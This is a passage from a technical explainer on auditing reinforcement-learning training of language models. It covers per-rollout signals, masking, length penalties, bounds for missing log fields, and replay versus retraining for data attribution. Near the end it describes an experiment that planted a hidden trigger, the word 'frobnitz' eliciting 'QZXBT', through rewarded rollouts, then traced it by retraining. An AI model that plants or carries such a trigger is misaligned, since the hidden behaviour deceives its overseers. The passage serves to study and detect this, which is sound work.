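Here S_i is the rollout's total training signal, n_i is its length in tokens, m_i is 0 if the trainer masked the rollout and 1 otherwise, and N is the loss divisor. With the soft penalty, no mask and the advantages from the opening table, the signals are +0.19 for A, +0.25 for B, −0.06 for C and −0.52 for D. B contributes more than A despite its penalty because it is about twice as long. D accounts for about half of the group's total absolute signal.

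When a check fails, the mismatch often shows the cause. If A and B have different recorded advantages although both are correct, the calculation is missing a reward term. If the advantages of A, B and C sum to zero without D, the trainer removed D before the comparison.

Simple counts can catch serious errors. Nautiyal compared the number of rollouts in each run with steps × batch size × group size, which was 1,000 × 4 × 4 = 16,000 in the main setup, and also checked whether each run had started afresh. These checks exposed a run that had silently resumed partway through an interrupted attempt. Its files mixed two runs, but it had passed a simpler test of whether training had taken place.

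This arithmetic can show that the recorded values are consistent, but not that the code applied them as described. Hugging Face's documentation, for instance, doesn't match its code on whether masked tokens count towards the `dapo` divisor. If the saved data include the tokens and the model's weights, a developer can settle such questions by running the update again. In the training framework vime, according to vLLM's *Fault Tolerance* page, one option saves the generated rollouts to a file and another loads them for training without starting the generation software. Running only the training part keeps its input fixed, according to vLLM's debugging guide, and so avoids the randomness of new rollouts. A developer could then compare the updates with a mask on and off.

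### Tracing a behaviour to its signal

Suppose a model often guesses an answer after very little reasoning, and its developer wants to know whether training encouraged this. The developer has to read the saved responses, or have a program read them, and label those that contain a guess. It is best to label them without looking at the scores, so that a wrong answer doesn't make a response look more like a guess. The developer then adds up the training signals of the labelled rollouts.

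Take a group of 16 with one correct response of 12,000 tokens, nine wrong guesses of 1,500 tokens each and six responses truncated at 20,480. The table gives the total signal for each kind of response, with a loss that averages over the group's tokens:

| Responses | Verifier score | Total signal, scores only | Total signal, soft penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | +1 | +0.31 | +0.24 |
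| Nine wrong guesses | −1 | −0.02 | +0.03 |
| Six truncated responses | −1 | −0.21 | −0.83 |

With the soft penalty, training slightly reinforced guessing, since the guesses scored better than the truncated responses. Someone who read only the scores would conclude that training discouraged it. The signal is about 0.05 higher with the penalty than without it, and this difference is the penalty's effect on the guesses. Calculating it requires recording the reward terms separately.

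If the one correct response had also been wrong, an accuracy filter would have dropped the group, and the guesses would have had no signal. A filter on the shaped reward would have kept the group and given each of the ten wrong answers an advantage of +0.77. The record therefore has to include the filter's decision for anyone to tell whether training reinforced these guesses.

The larger effect in the table is to make truncated responses less probable. Other responses must then become more probable, and those may well include more guesses, since guesses make up nine of the ten finished responses. How the probability is split between guesses and longer, complete solutions depends on the model and can't be determined from the record.

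A developer can add up the signals separately for responses truncated at the limit in mixed groups, those in zero-variance groups and those whose answer the verifier accepted. The totals show whether training discouraged truncation, ignored it or reinforced some of it.

Truncation can become more common during training even if truncated responses never have a positive advantage. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base with Hugging Face's trainer, a limit of 4,352 tokens and eight responses per prompt. Truncated responses always scored 0 and stayed in the loss, so none of them could have a positive advantage. After training on problems of mixed difficulty, the model hit the limit on 8.7 percent of test problems, up from 4.3 percent. On a harder set of problems, the share rose from 13.0 to 47.5 percent.

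One explanation is that training reinforced long responses that finished with the right answer, and this made other responses longer too. Two control runs fit this explanation. A run that rewarded any finished response with an explicit answer, right or wrong, reduced truncation on the test to 1.0 percent. A run with random rewards left it at 4.7 percent. Each control was run only once, so the evidence is only suggestive.

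With a per-rollout record, the developer could test the explanation more directly by grouping the finished responses by length and adding up their signals. If responses of 3,000 tokens or more had most of the positive signal, the explanation would become much more plausible. The record would also show how many truncated responses had any signal. On the mixed problems, the share of groups with identical scores rose from under 30 percent at the start of Chaudhry's runs to over 60 percent at the end, which left far fewer groups that could discourage truncation.

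### Bounds for missing fields

Many existing runs lack some of these fields, and a reader can sometimes reach a firm conclusion anyway by calculating the result under every possibility. Chaudhry does this for truncated test answers. On one set of prompts, GRPO scored 10.9 points higher than rejection-sampling fine-tuning, but the scoring counted every truncated response as wrong. Chaudhry therefore recalculated the gap under two extreme assumptions:

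- If every truncated response from the rejection-sampling models was correct and every one from the GRPO models was wrong, the gap would be 7.8 points.
- If the reverse was true, it would be 18.4 points.

GRPO is ahead in both cases, so its lead on the test doesn't depend on how one scores truncated responses. When Chaudhry let the models write up to 8,704 tokens, the gap was 15.0 points, which is within the bounds.

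Bounds become useless when too much is missing. The GRPO models hit the limit on 20 to 55 percent of the harder problems, and all the ranges for those problems include zero. For the models trained on mixed problems, the gap could be from about −9 to +51 points, judging from the reported accuracy and truncation rates. Chaudhry draws no conclusion from the harder problems.

The same method works for training signals. Suppose a reader has the scores and lengths of A, B, C and D but doesn't know whether the run used the soft penalty, or whether it masked D before the comparison, after it or not at all. This leaves six combinations:

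| Response | Lowest advantage | Highest advantage | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.71 | +1.15 | Reinforced in every case |
| B | +0.39 | +1.00 | Reinforced in every case |
| C | −1.41 | −0.52 | Discouraged in every case |
| D | −1.36 | 0 | Discouraged or ignored |

The reader can be sure that training on this group discouraged C, but not that it discouraged D. In the group with nine wrong guesses, a reader missing the same settings couldn't even tell whether training encouraged or discouraged the guesses.

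A missing setting for the whole run is easier to recover than missing values for each rollout. Suppose 100 truncated responses each have a signal of −0.01 if the trainer didn't mask them and zero if it did. If the reader doesn't know whether masking was on, the total is either −1 or 0, and one line from the configuration file could settle which. If masking was on but the record doesn't show which responses triggered it, the total can be anywhere from −1 to 0, and working it out requires data for every rollout.

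### What only retraining can show

Replaying the records gives the signal the model received. It can also give the signal the same rollouts would have had under a different rule, such as one without a length penalty. It can't show what model that rule would have produced, because the model would have generated different rollouts after the first changed update.

Rege (2026) makes this distinction precise in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*. Suppose a learner chooses between two options, receives a reward, updates and then chooses again. One can remove the first update and keep the second choice and its reward fixed, which Rege calls replay, or remove the update and let the changed learner make the second choice itself. These calculations measure different effects, and Rege gives an example in which they have opposite signs, so a training example can appear helpful when the later data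 stay fixed but harmful when the learner collects new data.

More detailed logs don't solve the problem in general. Rege proves that even someone who knew the result of replay for every possible later history, and how likely each was in the original run, couldn't always work out the second answer. They could if the learner influenced later data only through choices with known probabilities, and if the original run could have made all the relevant choices. A language model that answers a fixed list of prompts comes fairly close to this. But the calculation would have to reweight whole responses by the product of thousands of token ratios, so the estimate would probably be far too noisy to use.

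It is less clear how much the difference matters in practice. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how removing one piece of training data changes the final model. Its full method follows the effect through later updates and later sampling, while a simpler version ignores the sampling. The paper tests both on two simulated walking robots by removing sets of training data, retraining with new rollouts and comparing the predicted effects with the real ones. The rank correlation was 0.192 for the full method and 0.191 for the simpler one on the first robot, and 0.218 for both on the second.

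Ignoring later sampling therefore made the results almost no worse in these tests, which covered only two rounds of training. The correlations are also low, so both versions left most of the variation unexplained. Liu, Tang and colleagues prove that the effect of sampling can stay modest over many rounds, but the proof assumes a learning rate that falls over time, whereas DAPO's stays constant after a short warm-up. In another of their experiments, with a simulated lunar lander, some data that looked harmful over a short horizon was beneficial over a longer one. This is a reason for caution about methods that explain a checkpoint by the most recent batch of training data, such as the one in *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025).

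Retraining without particular rollouts tests their effect more directly. Nautiyal trained a model to write the nonsense word "QZXBT" when a prompt contained "frobnitz". After a short warm-up on ten examples, some rollouts containing the word received a bonus during GRPO training. In an earlier, closely matched setup, Nautiyal retrained the model without the rewarded rollouts. The share of test prompts that triggered the word fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points across three random seeds. Removing the same number of other rollouts changed nothing.

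Methods that tried to find the responsible rollouts from gradients, without retraining, did much worse. They could identify the training steps that had changed the model, but simply ranking steps by gradient size did about as well. Nautiyal explains that gradient size mainly reflects how many groups had varied rewards, which a per-rollout record already contains. Within the steps that had changed the model, no method was clearly better than chance at picking out the rollouts that received the bonus.

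Retraining results vary with the random seed. In three runs with identical settings but different seeds, the planted word appeared on 100, 40 and 70 percent of the test prompts. If a developer trained one model with a length penalty and one without, and their guessing rates differed by 30 percentage points, the developer couldn't rule out that the seeds had caused the difference.
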